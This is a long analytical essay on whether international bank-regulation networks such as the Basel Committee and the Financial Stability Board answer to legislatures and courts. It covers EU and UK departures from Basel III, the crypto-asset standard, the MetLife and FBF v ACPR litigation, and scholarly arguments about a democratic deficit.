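Parliament and the Council have had more success changing the rules afterwards. When the EU adopted the first part of Basel III in 2013, Parliament refused to approve the international agreement as it stood and reopened several points. It also insisted on limiting bankers' bonuses, normally to the level of their fixed pay, which Basel III did not require. Fromage adds that the Council was also less willing than before to simply copy the Basel text, although several national governments had helped shape it through the G20 and the FSB.

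The small-business discount shows how such a change works. Basel III raised the requirement for total capital (core capital plus weaker kinds) from 8 to 10.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, including its buffer. For loans to small firms, EU law multiplies the risk-weighted amount by 0.7619, which is 8 divided by 10.5. A €1m loan with a risk weight of 75 per cent counts as €750,000, so Basel III would require €78,750 of capital. The discount reduces the weighted amount to about €571,000 and the capital to €60,000, the same as before the reform.

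In December 2014 the Basel Committee's peer reviewers graded the EU "materially non-compliant" overall, although they found most of the 14 parts they examined compliant or largely compliant. Two parts lowered the overall grade. The reviewers found the rules on banks' credit models materially non-compliant, partly because of the small-business discount. They gave the lowest grade to the rules on losses from derivatives counterparties, because the EU had exempted many trades with companies, pension funds and governments from a new capital charge.

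Despite the grade, the legislators extended the discount to larger loans in 2019, added a similar one for infrastructure projects, and kept both in the 2024 law that introduced the output floor. European companies that borrow from banks pressed Brussels to keep the discount, and the United States continued to treat EU banks much as before. The legislators could also argue that small firms default independently of one another, so loans to them require less capital, although the reviewers evidently did not accept the size of the discount.

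The EU adopts each of the IASB's accounting standards through a formal endorsement procedure, in which Parliament or the Council can object before the standard takes effect. Fromage notes that no such procedure exists for Basel standards. Legislators instead consider them as part of long banking bills, where the Commission can argue that the EU's negotiators will lose credibility if the law departs too far from what they agreed.

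### British capital rules after Brexit

The UK had a vote on EU legislation until it left the EU. It has since moved the detailed capital rules from statute to the Prudential Regulation Authority's rulebook. British law gives Parliament 21 sitting days to object before the government ratifies a treaty, but Basel standards are not treaties. Parliament therefore votes on neither the standards nor the rules that implement them.

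The UK Parliament has some access to information. Under a 2023 statute, the financial regulators must notify parliamentary committees when they consult on new rules, and must respond when a committee makes representations. The House of Lords set up a new committee for financial regulation in 2024. These powers apply only once a draft is published, after the regulators' officials have negotiated the international text.

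The committees can still make a difference, as the argument over the small-business discount showed. The UK inherited the discount from the EU, and the Authority proposed to abolish it in line with Basel III. In 2024 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to drop the plan, as did many lenders. That September the Authority published rules that removed the discount but lowered a separate requirement, which it sets for each bank individually, so that total capital for this lending would not rise. Peer reviewers who compare the rule with the Basel text will find nothing wrong because the two now match, although the banks hold about as much capital as before. A member of parliament would need a good adviser to notice the offsetting reduction.

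The larger British departure was the delay of the remaining rules to 2027. The Authority decided on it after consulting the Treasury, and Parliament did not vote on it. The delay suited ministers, who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, but the refusal came from a regulator that had helped to write the standard.

### The crypto-asset standard

A newer standard has been agreed, resisted and reopened within four years. In December 2022 the Committee's overseers endorsed capital rules for banks that hold crypto-assets, which are digital tokens such as bitcoin, recorded and transferred on shared electronic ledgers. The rules treat tokens that represent ordinary assets, and certain stablecoins (tokens that aim to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar), broadly like the underlying assets. Most other tokens are considered riskier and get a risk weight of 1,250 per cent. Banks must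 hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, and 8 per cent of 1,250 per cent is 100 per cent, so a bank has to fund such a token entirely with capital.

The dispute was mainly about the boundary between the groups. The Committee thought banks could not yet adequately control the risks of open blockchains, which are ledgers that anyone can use without permission. Highly rated government bonds normally have a risk weight of zero, but if a bank holds $10m of them as tokens on an open blockchain, the standard can require $10m of capital. Banks that wanted to use such ledgers regarded this as close to a ban.

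The Basel Committee soon postponed the starting date by one year, according to Markets Media's *Basel Committee Defers Crypto Standard*. The Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision reiterate commitment to Basel III implementation* (2024) set the new date at 1 January 2026. In July 2024 the Committee published amendments, chiefly to clarify which stablecoins qualified for the lighter treatment, and its *Cryptoasset standard amendments* (2024) confirmed the date.

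Meanwhile, the European Parliament and the Council had included temporary rules in the EU's 2024 banking law that generally treat a tokenised bond like the bond itself, so the $10m holding in the example would need no capital. They kept the 1,250 per cent weight for bitcoin and similar assets. In July 2025 the US Congress passed a law to bring stablecoin issuers under federal regulation, while the Trump administration was encouraging banks to enter the market. Hong Kong put the Basel standard into force by its starting date. American and British regulators did not, and Singapore postponed it by at least a year.

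According to Investment Executive's *Basel Committee to accelerate crypto review*, a group of industry associations had asked the Committee during 2025 to pause and revise its cryptoasset standard. At its meeting in Mexico City that November, the Basel Committee (2025) agreed to speed up a review of parts of the standard, citing "recent cryptoasset market developments". It did not mention in the announcement that important members were not going to apply the standard, and it did not change the starting date, then six weeks away. At the same meeting, the Committee decided to review its stable funding rule in the areas where peer reviewers had found the same deviations in several jurisdictions, so it may change a text when enough members depart from it in the same way.

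The Basel Committee announced that its overseers had endorsed the crypto review in March 2026, together with a review of its standard for the largest banks. In May the Bank for International Settlements published a statement that the work was progressing. When the Committee met in Indonesia at the end of September, it expected to give an update by the end of the year, according to Mondaq's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026), which covers the Committee's November meeting, reports that the review was continuing. The crypto standard therefore remains in the Basel framework while the Committee reconsiders it, although its start date has passed.

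It was mostly governments and regulators that refused to apply the crypto standard. Neither Congress nor the British Parliament voted to reject it, and the EU's legislators adopted part of it. Since the Basel Committee does not publish its members' positions, no outsider can establish whether the American representatives argued for a review because Congress had passed a stablecoin law, because the administration favoured the industry, or because they had come to think the rule was badly designed.

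### Whether refusal is enough

Defenders of the networks can reasonably claim these cases prove that informal standards do not override domestic politics, since every government involved was able to refuse. Between 2023 and 2026 the United States withdrew its plan to complete Basel III and proposed a looser one, the UK and the EU postponed rules they had agreed to, and neither American nor British regulators applied the crypto standard on time, although the Committee's overseers had endorsed it.

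Most of the recorded cases, though, come from large jurisdictions. The United States risks little by refusing, because foreign banks and regulators need access to its markets whatever it does about Basel, and the EU has kept its equivalence decision in place through every American delay. South Africa's parliament, by contrast, rushed through changes to five statutes under the threat of grey-listing. Size is only part of the explanation, since Ethiopia largely ignored Basel with little harm while it kept foreign banks out. Refusal is harmful for small countries that also depend on foreign banks, investors or lenders. Singapore's delay on crypto-assets suggests that a small financial centre can hold back fairly safely once bigger ones have done so, but delaying would have been much riskier if the United States had been applying the rule.

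Parliaments also reject terms after their negotiators have made concessions. The 72.5 per cent floor was a compromise between governments that wanted very different things, and each presumably gave way on other points to get it. A legislature that strikes out the part it dislikes keeps whatever its side gained, which gives the other members reason to do the same. The British delay was a response to American uncertainty. The EU's legislators foresaw this problem, and their 2024 law let the Commission postpone the market risk rules if other major jurisdictions fell behind. The Commission then did so. This reduces the harm to European banks but makes the effective date of an EU law depend partly on decisions in Washington.

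A more serious objection is that officials can use a network to bypass their own legislature. A regulator who expects to lose an argument at home can agree the rule abroad first, then present it as an international commitment that would be embarrassing to break. McHenry suspected the Federal Reserve of something like this in 2017. Fromage observes that Basel standards limit the choices of European legislators, but also give European authorities a way to impose their own preferences on others.

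There is limited historical evidence that regulators use international agreements to evade their legislatures outright. The 1988 accord helped American regulators overcome their banks' objections, but Congress had told them to seek higher capital requirements abroad. In 2023 Barr could cite an international agreement that his own institution had joined, but this did not save his proposal. Evasion probably works better on subjects that legislators do not follow, and successful cases would attract little attention. Lall found that legislatures rarely examine technical capital rules closely, which gives some reason to worry.

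It also matters who refuses. In the American case, banks organised much of the pressure, sympathetic members of Congress passed it on, and appointed officials took the decision. *U.S. Agency Independence and the Global Democracy Deficit* (Hubble 2013) points out that the Federal Reserve's governors are not a democratic body either, so the contrast between accountable domestic rule-making and unaccountable networks is weaker than critics assume. This is a good reply to people who idealise domestic procedure, but it also weakens the defence that a national regulator's freedom to say no amounts to democratic control. The American reversal of 2026 has a better claim to be democratic than the British delay, because it followed an election that changed who ran the agencies, but few voters can have been thinking about risk weights.

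Parliaments could get better information without damaging the talks. Fromage recommends that all the European institutions that attend Basel meetings give confidential oral briefings to members of the European Parliament and national parliaments, modelled on the ECB's existing exchanges with Parliament about bank supervision. She opposes giving Parliament its own place in Basel consultations, because that would blur the division of powers and add another voice to an already divided European side. With the briefings, legislators would learn which points were contentious while their negotiators could still change position. The drawback of confidentiality is that members could not tell voters what they had learned.

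Denmark goes further for EU business. Its ministers must present their negotiating position on important decisions to a parliamentary committee, and cannot proceed if a majority opposes it. That works for ministers who depend on parliament's confidence, but it would be much harder to apply to an independent central bank. Requiring regulators to explain their position before they agree to a standard, as the United States does for insurance, would be easier to reconcile with independence. The regulators would still decide, but the legislature would hear their position before the agreement was final.

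## Can a court or an independent reviewer examine a network's decision?

A legislature that knows its regulators' negotiating position can object to the policy, but someone must also check whether officials stayed within their powers and followed their own procedures. Domestic courts do much of this checking within their own countries. No court hears a challenge to a Basel Committee or FSB standard itself, so an injured party has to sue over what its own government does with the standard.

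### Why nobody can sue over the standard itself

Courts review acts that change someone's legal position. Basel standards and FSB recommendations have no legal force, so a bank that objects to one has no legal injury until its national regulator acts.

A claimant also needs a defendant, and the Basel Committee cannot be one because it has no legal personality. The FSB is a Swiss association, and Swiss law generally lets a member challenge in court a resolution that breaks the law or the association's articles. Insurers and borrowers are not members, and the members have little reason to sue over decisions they could have blocked in the Plenary.

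The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the secretariats of the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, is also largely immune from the Swiss courts under a 1987 agreement with Switzerland. The few exceptions include disputes with customers of its banking business. The agreement also protects its archives, so a judge could not simply order it to hand over a secretariat's papers.

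The legal scholars Mengie and Arcuri (2019), in *The Global Financial Regulatory System and the Rule of Law*, ask what would happen if the Basel Committee ignored its own charter, which imposes no legal obligations. They find no formal mechanism for those affected to hold it to account. The Committee's peer reviews and the assessments by the IMF and the World Bank examine how countries apply the standards, not how the Committee made them. The governors and heads of supervision could send a text back, but they are not really outsiders.

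### Suing over the domestic measure

A bank can challenge the national rule that implements a standard in court, as it can any other rule. An agreement in Basel gives the regulator no extra legal power, but the court has no authority over the agreement. If the court strikes down the rule, the standard is unchanged and other countries can still apply it.

Timing also limits review, because courts usually wait until a rule is final. The Federal Reserve made this argument when Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sued over the pending capital rules. By the time a court can hear such a case, the international negotiations have been over for years.

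### The insurers on the FSB's list

The best test of this route is the FSB's list of "global systemically important insurers", whose failure it expected to cause serious disruption to the world's financial system and economy. The FSB named nine insurers on 18 July 2013, of which three were American (AIG, Prudential Financial and MetLife), five were European and one was Chinese.

The FSB used a scoring method that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors published on the same day. Activities outside traditional insurance carried 45 per cent of the weight and links with other financial firms 40 per cent. Size, international reach and the difficulty of replacing the company's services carried 5 per cent each. A company's score on each measure depended on its share of the total for all the insurers assessed. A company with 10 per cent of the group's total size and 2 per cent of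 its activities outside traditional insurance would get 0.5 points for size and 0.9 for those activities.

The FSB announced that tighter supervision and higher capital requirements "will apply" to the nine companies, but it did not publish their scores. In his Senate testimony, *The Role of the Financial Stability Board in the U.S. Regulatory Framework*, Eugene Scalia (2015) said that the FSB also did not tell the companies their results in advance, so they had no chance to correct mistakes, and that there was "no court to contest the designation". Scalia was one of MetLife's lawyers, and his testimony presents the companies' side.

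Only national authorities could give the list legal effect. In the United States that power belonged to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created in 2010. The Council can place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. This requires the votes of two-thirds of the Council's ten voting members, including its chair, the Treasury secretary. The company can put its case to the Council and has 30 days to sue after a final decision. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose heads had votes on the Council, also held the American seats in the FSB.

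The Council designated Prudential in September 2013 and MetLife in December 2014. Roy Woodall, the Council's independent insurance expert, voted against both. He wrote that the FSB's declaration on Prudential had "overtaken the Council's own determination process". On MetLife, he argued that refusing to designate the company would have looked like failing to keep international commitments. He later told the Senate that international bodies might be exerting "inappropriate influence" on American policy (Insurance Journal, 2015).

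Scalia made the argument in legal terms. He said that an official who has already agreed that a company's distress would disrupt the global system can hardly decide afterwards, with an open mind, that the same distress could not threaten the American system. American courts have sent cases back to agencies because one of several decision-makers had prejudged them. Scalia acknowledged that there was no record of what the American officials had done in the FSB, and he did not accuse them of bias.

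The order of events complicates this account. The Council designated AIG on 8 July 2013, ten days before the FSB published its list. It had also proposed Prudential's designation in June, and on 16 July it told MetLife that its case had reached the final stage of review. The two processes overlapped, so American officials may have taken their own conclusions to the FSB rather than adopted the FSB's. The MetLife vote is also hard to explain by foreign control alone, because nine of the ten voting members backed the designation and six of those nine came from agencies with no seat in the FSB.

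The Senate hearing record *FSOC Accountability* (2015) contains two interpretations of the overlap between the FSB's and FSOC's lists. The American Council of Life Insurers, the industry's trade association, repeated the concern that the FSB had "preordained" the designations. Better Markets thought the match suggested that FSOC's decisions had merit. But agreement between two bodies is good evidence only if they reached their views separately, and three institutions took part in both. Without minutes from the FSB, outsiders cannot tell who influenced whom.

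### What the court decided about MetLife

MetLife sued the Council in January 2015. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Fin. Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the US District Court for the District of Columbia rescinded the designation on two main grounds.

The Council had departed from its own 2012 guidance, which committed it to considering how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. In MetLife's case, it assumed the company was in distress and considered only the effects. It had also changed its view of how much damage counts as a threat to financial stability. An agency may change its interpretation of a statute if it explains why, but the Council insisted that it had not changed its position.

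The Council had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The Supreme Court had ruled the year before, in a case about power stations, that an agency acted unreasonably by ignoring costs when deciding whether to regulate. Collyer applied the same reasoning to the Council.

Neither ground required her to decide whether the FSB's list had prejudged the outcome, so Woodall's question went unanswered. She noted that MetLife had made many other arguments but that these two failings were enough to settle the case. Courts commonly leave such questions alone when they can decide a case on narrower grounds. The District Court's order granted MetLife's motion on two of its claims and part of a third, and denied the rest. MetLife won because the Council had broken American rules, and it would have won on the same grounds if the FSB had never existed.

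The government appealed, but the appeals court dismissed the case in January 2018 at both sides' request. Prudential, which had not sued, remained under Federal Reserve supervision until October 2018, when the Council voted unanimously to release it, the National Law Review reported. It was the last company in that category. The legal scholar Jeremy Kress called the release unwise and illegal in *The Last SIFI* (short for "systemically important financial institution"). But a policyholder who agreed with him would have struggled to show a court an injury, as would a depositor who thinks a capital rule is too lenient.

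The ruling had no legal effect on the FSB's list, and the FSB named MetLife again in November 2016, eight months after Collyer's decision. The FSB published no new list in 2017 or 2018, suspended the listing process at the start of 2020 and ended it in December 2022. Insurance supervisors replaced it with a framework that focuses mainly on risky activities across the industry, much as Prudential and MetLife had asked the Council to do. The court case may have contributed to this change by making the list unenforceable against one of the largest companies on it. The American government had also changed its position by then, and the published record does not show which mattered more.

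### How a French court reached non-binding EU guidelines

European banks had more success in getting judges to examine soft law directly. The leading case is *Fédération bancaire française v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (*FBF v ACPR*), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2021. It concerned guidelines that the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, issued in March 2016 on how banks should design and sell retail products. For example, a bank should market a product only if its features, charges and risks suit its intended customers.

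The guidelines were not binding, but national supervisors and banks had to "make every effort to comply". Each supervisor had two months to tell the EBA whether it complied and, if not, why. In September 2017 the French supervisor, the ACPR, announced that it complied. The French Banking Federation asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the announcement, arguing that the EBA had no power to issue the guidelines. The French judges asked the Court of Justice for a ruling.

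The Court of Justice ruled that nobody could sue to annul the guidelines, because such actions can challenge only measures intended to have binding legal effects. The European Banking Authority (EBA) had a power "to exhort and to persuade", and supervisors could depart from its guidelines if they gave reasons. But a national court can ask the Court of Justice whether any act of an EU institution is valid, including a non-binding one. The banking federation did not have to show that the guidelines concerned it directly and individually. EU law lets each country decide who may bring the national case.

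The Court of Justice then held that it must review the guidelines strictly, because EU legislators had defined the EBA's powers precisely. The guidelines' lack of binding force did not make the review less strict, since guidelines can lead supervisors to press banks into changing their practices significantly. Legislators could override the guidelines by passing a different law, but the EBA still had to keep within its powers. This reasoning conflicts with the defence of regulatory networks on the ground that parliaments are free to refuse their standards, although the Court was ruling only on an EU agency.

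The Court of Justice upheld the guidelines, as the ACPR (2021) reported. The Conseil d'État had pointed out that, apart from a directive on mortgages, none of the laws the EBA cited contained provisions on the governance of retail products. The Court found enough support for the guidelines in the EBA's general tasks and in broad requirements for sound management. A commentary on the Oxford law faculty's website, *Remains of the Day* (2022), compares this with the latitude the Court gives the European Central Bank on monetary policy. Another commentary, *Case C-911/19 Fédération Bancaire Française*, calls the reasoning ambiguous because the Court denies that the guidelines bind anyone and then reviews them anyway.

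Gentile (2021) describes the case and a Bulgarian one from the same year as the first in which the Court of Justice considered the validity of EU recommendations and guidelines. Review by this route depends on national judges referring the case to the Court. Quelhas reports in *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review* that the banking federation later challenged EBA guidelines in the Conseil d'État again, and that this time the French judges did not refer the case.

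If the ACPR instead announced that it complied with a Basel Committee guideline, the federation could still challenge the announcement in France, but the Conseil d'État could consider only whether the ACPR had acted lawfully. It could not refer questions about the Committee to a higher court, because no treaty gives any court jurisdiction to answer them. It would also have no law by which to judge the Committee. EU legislators wrote the EBA's mandate, but the Committee's own overseers approve its charter and can change it.

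A Basel text can become reviewable once it enters EU law. For instance, the EBA has used its guidelines to apply the Committee's 2016 standards on interest rate risk, and judges can examine those guidelines. They would ask whether the EBA had the power to adopt the content, not whether the Committee had developed it fairly.

### Audits, evaluations and reviews for the G20

The two networks do accept some examination of their work, none of which can overturn a decision.

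| Review | Who does it | What it covers | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the FSB's accounts | External auditor, reporting to the Plenary | Financial statements | The Plenary can demand corrections |
| Evaluations of past reforms | Mostly officials from member institutions | Effects of reforms already in place | The same bodies may revise the reform |
| Review of implementation for the G20 | A former FSB chair and four serving Plenary members | How the FSB promotes and monitors reforms | Recommendations to the G20 |

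The audit is the most independent of the three but also the narrowest. The auditor checks whether the FSB recorded its spending properly, and the FSB publishes the auditor's report with its annual accounts. The auditor has no mandate to assess whether a recommendation was sound or whether the FSB considered the objections to it.

The FSB adopted a framework for evaluating reforms in 2017. Its largest evaluation, published in 2021, examined the reforms meant to stop governments from having to rescue big banks. Claudia Buch, then vice president of the German central bank, led the group responsible, which took advice from academics and published a draft for comment. The evaluation concluded that the reforms had made banks more resilient and brought net benefits to society, but that obstacles to closing a failing bank remained. Two years later, the Swiss government arranged a takeover of Credit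 Suisse instead of using the plan prepared for the bank's failure. This does not prove the evaluation wrong, since it had identified the obstacles. But the institutions that designed the reforms had also judged their success, and the FSB chooses which reforms to evaluate.

Randal Quarles, who chaired the review of implementation for the G20, was running a private investment firm when the FSB appointed him (FSB, 2025). But his term as FSB chair, from December 2018 to December 2021, fell within the 15 years under review. The remit did not cover whether outsiders had received a fair hearing, which was the insurers' complaint. The review has had some effect, since the FSB's chair named better monitoring as a priority in the annual report (FSB, 2026) after the first findings of a slowdown. The next steps are mainly up to the Plenary, which includes the members that are behind on the reforms.

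National audit offices are further removed from the networks. The Government Accountability Office's study of the Basel III negotiations could examine only the American side, and its public version had to omit sensitive passages. Audit offices in other countries could do similar studies of their own regulators, and together these studies would give a fuller picture of a negotiation.

The International Monetary Fund has gone further with its Independent Evaluation Office, which it set up in 2001. The office chooses its own subjects, and its director reports to the executive board, not to management, and cannot join the Fund's staff afterwards. In 2011 it published a report that criticised the Fund for failing to warn of the financial crisis and attributed the failure partly to its economists thinking too much alike. The office cannot reverse a decision, but it can see internal documents and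 publish criticism that management would rather avoid. Neither the Basel Committee nor the FSB has a similar office. The governors who oversee the Committee could set one up without a treaty, by the same kind of decision that created the Committee in 1974.

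## Is "democratic deficit" the right charge?

The phrase "democratic deficit" came into use in the 1970s as a criticism of the European Community, where ministers made laws in private and the European Parliament could do little to stop them. Critics now apply it to regulatory networks, meaning that people live under rules their elected representatives don't control. Neither the Basel Committee nor the FSB answers to a court or an independent reviewer, but that does not prove the charge, since democracies also limit political control over many of their own agencies. The argument is about legitimacy, in the sense of a right to set rules for others, and scholars have taken five main positions on it.

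### Voluntary standards and domestic law

Slaughter describes a world order in which national institutions, rather than states acting as single units, deal with one another directly. Nobody has to hand power to a central authority. The case that this creates no democratic deficit has three premises:

1. A network's standard binds nobody until a national authority adopts it.
2. The authority can adopt it only under domestic law, with the consultation, hearings and court review which that law provides.
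3. People who control the step that binds them have all the control that democracy requires.

Barr and Miller admit that the Committee can look like a secretive club, but argue that its procedures and domestic ones strengthen each other. During the Basel II talks, the Federal Reserve largely supported the accord, the Comptroller of the Currency attacked its complexity, and the FDIC warned that it would cut capital too far. The agencies argued in speeches and before Congress, so outsiders learned what the negotiators were disputing. Most countries have a single bank supervisor, which Barr and Miller accept makes the process less open.

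Barr and Miller also cite China and India, which at first kept a version of the 1988 capital rule and planned to adopt only the supervision and disclosure parts of Basel II. They considered the burden bearable, although this approach probably meant that Chinese and Indian banks would hold more capital than some foreign competitors.

The third premise is the weak one, because a right to refuse is worth little if refusing would do a country too much harm. Barr and Miller concede this for poorer countries. They found more than 30 letters in which governments seeking IMF loans promised to improve their compliance with the Committee's *Core Principles*. Barr and Miller write that once lenders attach such conditions, the Committee gains real power to impose policy.

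American critics say that the domestic step is often a formality even in a rich country. Skinner (2023), a legal scholar, told a House subcommittee that most of the bank rules then under consideration purported to honour commitments regulators had made to their foreign counterparts. The agencies later withdrew those rules, which weakens her argument. In further testimony, Skinner (2024) argued that non-binding standards also enter American supervisory practice, and that legislatures never authorised the bodies that write them. Her point about supervision is stronger. Agencies must normally publish a draft rule for comment, but they often issue guidance far less openly. When they did consult on detailed guidance for Basel II, they received 18 comments, almost all from the largest banks.

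Her claim about authority is only partly right. The 1983 lending statute expressly authorised American banking agencies to consult foreign supervisors and reach understandings with them. It does not mention climate policy, so her objection is stronger against the Network for Greening the Financial System, a climate group of central banks and supervisors that the Federal Reserve joined in 2020. But the Federal Reserve left in January 2025, as defenders of voluntary standards would expect.

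### The comparison with central banks

Hubble thinks critics seldom ask whether democracy is the right standard for judging a network. Democracies deliberately keep some decisions away from elections, often including those about bank regulation. If citizens regard a central bank as legitimate even though they cannot vote out its governors, it seems odd to demand more of a committee of central bankers.

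The American arrangements support his description. The Federal Reserve pays its costs from the interest on its securities, and the comptroller's office charges fees to banks, so Congress cannot discipline either by cutting its budget. Presidents influence the Federal Reserve mainly through appointments, and governors serve terms of up to 14 years.

The best reply is that a legislature made these officials independent and can reverse that decision. *Unelected Power*, a book by the former Bank of England deputy governor Paul Tucker, sets out conditions under which a democracy may delegate power to independent agencies. *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, explains that on this view the law sets an agency's goals and the agency chooses its instruments, such as the level of interest rates. Heynen (2026) likewise treats the Federal Reserve as an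 agent of Congress, and wants Congress to protect the Fed's independence while narrowing its discretion.

No legislature can rewrite the Basel Committee's charter, although Congress can change what American officials may do there. The central bank governors and heads of supervision can rewrite the charter, and they are the officials whose power is in question.

The comparison also works better for interest rates than for capital rules. Central banks are usually made independent because politicians facing an election are tempted to cut interest rates and let prices rise later. Barr and Miller observe that independence raises more doubts when a central bank also regulates banks, and that capital standards involve policy choices about which people can reasonably disagree. A higher requirement makes taxpayers safer but may make some loans more expensive, and expertise alone cannot determine how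 to weigh one against the other.

Domestic control of independent agencies is weakest in their foreign dealings. Conti-Brown and Zaring (2021) call the foreign policy role of these agencies "both necessary and unconstrained". In their account, the Federal Reserve has sometimes taken a cosmopolitan line against the wishes of the president and Congress, and at other times has pursued national interests at the expense of allies. If the Federal Reserve is poorly supervised abroad, Hubble's comparison does little to defend the Committee.

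### Compulsion behind formal choice

Other scholars think the deficit is real and that informality helps to cause it. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued in 2006 that governments, above all powerful ones, choose informal coalitions because these free them from the constraints of international law and domestic politics. In *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), he and the political scientist George Downs described how powerful states keep that freedom. These states negotiate many narrow agreements instead of a few broad ones, avoid creating independent courts and secretariats, and move to another forum when weaker states gain influence in the current one.

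Narrow agreements make it harder for weak states to bargain. In a broad negotiation, a group of poor countries could withhold support on trade until it got something on banking. If central bankers set bank capital rules and trade officials set tariffs in separate talks, the group has less to bargain with in each.

In banking, the argument also depends on the premise that refusing the Committee's standards is damaging. *The Basel Committee and Global Governance* (Alexander 2003) calls them increasingly obligatory. Mengie and Arcuri add that an informal system sets no fixed limits on power, so those with political and financial strength can shape it in their favour. The formal freedom to refuse does not amount to consent if refusing is damaging, the powerful write the rules, and executives can avoid scrutiny at home.

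The strongest objection is that informality is not what compels small countries to comply. A small democracy cannot easily stay out of the WTO either, even if its parliament ratified the treaty. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) argues that such a country's consent is hardly voluntary, because staying out would be so costly. Turning the Basel standards into a treaty would leave a small country just as dependent on foreign banks, and might add penalties for not complying.

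Buchanan and Keohane also think weak states generally have more to fear from what powerful states do outside institutions than from their dominance within them. The history of bank capital rules supports this. British and American regulators reached a bilateral agreement in 1987, and according to Alexander, the Committee based its draft for the 1988 accord on it. Without a Committee, other countries might have faced a standard that two governments had written alone.

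A treaty organisation can give countries something in return for the pressure it puts on them. A small WTO member has a seat, a vote and a right to bring disputes, whereas a small country that adopts Basel standards may have none of these in the Committee. Benvenisti and Downs therefore have a good case about who gets a say, even if a treaty would not make the standards any easier to refuse.

Barr and Miller raise the further difficulty that outside pressure can help citizens against their own government. They write that entrenched interests in South Korea blocked the country from adopting Basel principles before the Asian financial crisis, and that the IMF then worked with local reformers to push them through. The example is awkward for them because South Korea was already a democracy. Koreans may have gained safer banks, but outsiders in effect overrode a decision made by their own political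 system. Their other example, China, avoids this problem because its citizens had no elected legislature to bypass. Barr and Miller themselves advise caution about justifying external pressure in the name of democracy.

### The argument that networks are too weak

In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, Verdier (2009) disputes the claim that networks provide effective global governance. When he introduced the article on the international law blog Opinio Juris (2009), he named Slaughter's book as the main statement of that claim. He thinks networks can solve some cooperation problems, but not those where members are in conflict over who gains and who loses, or where they have a reason to break the agreement.

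If two supervisors need a common form for exchanging information, any sensible form will do, and neither gains by abandoning it later. Capital requirements are harder because a country can gain by holding back while others raise theirs. Suppose two countries would each gain $3bn a year if both raised them. If only one does, its banks lose business and it ends up $1bn worse off, while the other gains $4bn. If neither raises them, nothing changes for either.

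| | Country B raises requirements | Country B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Country A raises requirements | A gains $3bn, B gains $3bn | A loses $1bn, B gains $4bn |
| Country A holds back | A gains $4bn, B loses $1bn | Neither gains |

Whatever the other country does, each is $1bn better off holding back, so both hold back and miss the $3bn. A penalty of more than $1bn would change the result, but a network has no power to impose one. The countries may also disagree about which common standard to choose, as in the three-year argument over the output floor. A network has no vote or court to settle such a dispute, and it cannot easily offer the loser something in another field.

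If this is right, the people harmed are those who lose their savings or jobs when a bank fails because regulators agreed on too little or did not carry out what they agreed. Critics who fear an unaccountable world government would then be worrying about the wrong problem.

*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009) defends networks against Verdier, whom it interprets as saying that members can simply ignore them. It lists achievements in bank capital, the mutual recognition of drug regulation, and accounting standards. Bank capital is the most telling example because it involved real conflicts of interest. Barr and Miller call the 1988 accord one of the most successful international regulatory efforts ever attempted, and Basel III more than doubled the core capital minimum, even without its buffer.

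The theory also allows for more cooperation than a single round suggests, because supervisors deal with one another for decades. If country B would respond to any breach by permanently dropping its own higher requirement, country A would gain an extra $1bn in the first year of a breach and lose $3bn in every later year. The same reasoning explains how cooperation breaks down, as when American delays led the UK and the EU to hold back their own rules. Verdier's prediction fits the last few years better than it fits the first accord.

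A network can be too weak to bind some countries and still compel others in the way Benvenisti describes. The United States can ignore a Basel standard, but a government seeking an IMF loan cannot. The remedies for the two problems conflict, because strengthening networks means giving them votes, penalties or courts, and officials with such powers need closer control than officials who can only recommend.

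### A more moderate standard

Buchanan and Keohane look for a test that international institutions could realistically pass. They argue that the consent of states is not enough, because dictatorships have no legitimate authority to pass on. They give more weight to the consent of democracies and treat its absence as a strong sign that something is wrong. But democratic consent does not show that foreigners' interests were considered, and voters have very little influence over international officials. They also do not require global democracy for now, because there is no worldwide public that debates common problems and no structure through which it could decide them.

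Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, a critic of their proposal, summarises it as a combination of democratic consent, substantive criteria and conditions about knowledge. There are three substantive criteria:

- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution does not persist in violating basic human rights.
- Comparative benefit: no feasible alternative would do significantly better at a reasonable cost.
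- Integrity: the institution's conduct does not depart grossly from its own procedures and goals.

An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these criteria it meets, and the more fully it meets them. Outsiders often cannot check this directly, so Buchanan and Keohane add that an institution must provide reliable information, justify its main policies in public, and allow people to challenge what it does and even whom it answers to. They compare an institution that keeps refusing information to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic look at the car, in which case the buyer can fairly assume the worst.

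Their standard covers networks of regulators, although they do not assess the Basel Committee. The Committee would easily pass on human rights. It probably passes on comparative benefit too, since the realistic alternatives are purely national rules, deals between a few large countries, or a treaty that might take many years. Integrity is harder to judge. Several of the largest members have not kept their promise to implement the rules fully and on time, but the Committee publicly gave the EU a poor grade, which an institution that shielded its powerful members would not have done.

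The Committee does worst on openness to challenge. It publishes its drafts and the comments it receives, but its charter does not require it to reply, and its members' positions stay secret. Outsiders can object to a risk weight, but they have no procedure for arguing that the Committee should answer to somebody else.

Buchanan and Keohane also rely on independent groups to gather and interpret information. Officials have a reason to behave well if they do not know how much these groups have pieced together. Buchanan and Keohane's examples are human rights and the environment, where such groups are numerous. A few, such as Better Markets, work on bank capital, but most of the outsiders with the data and skills work for banks.

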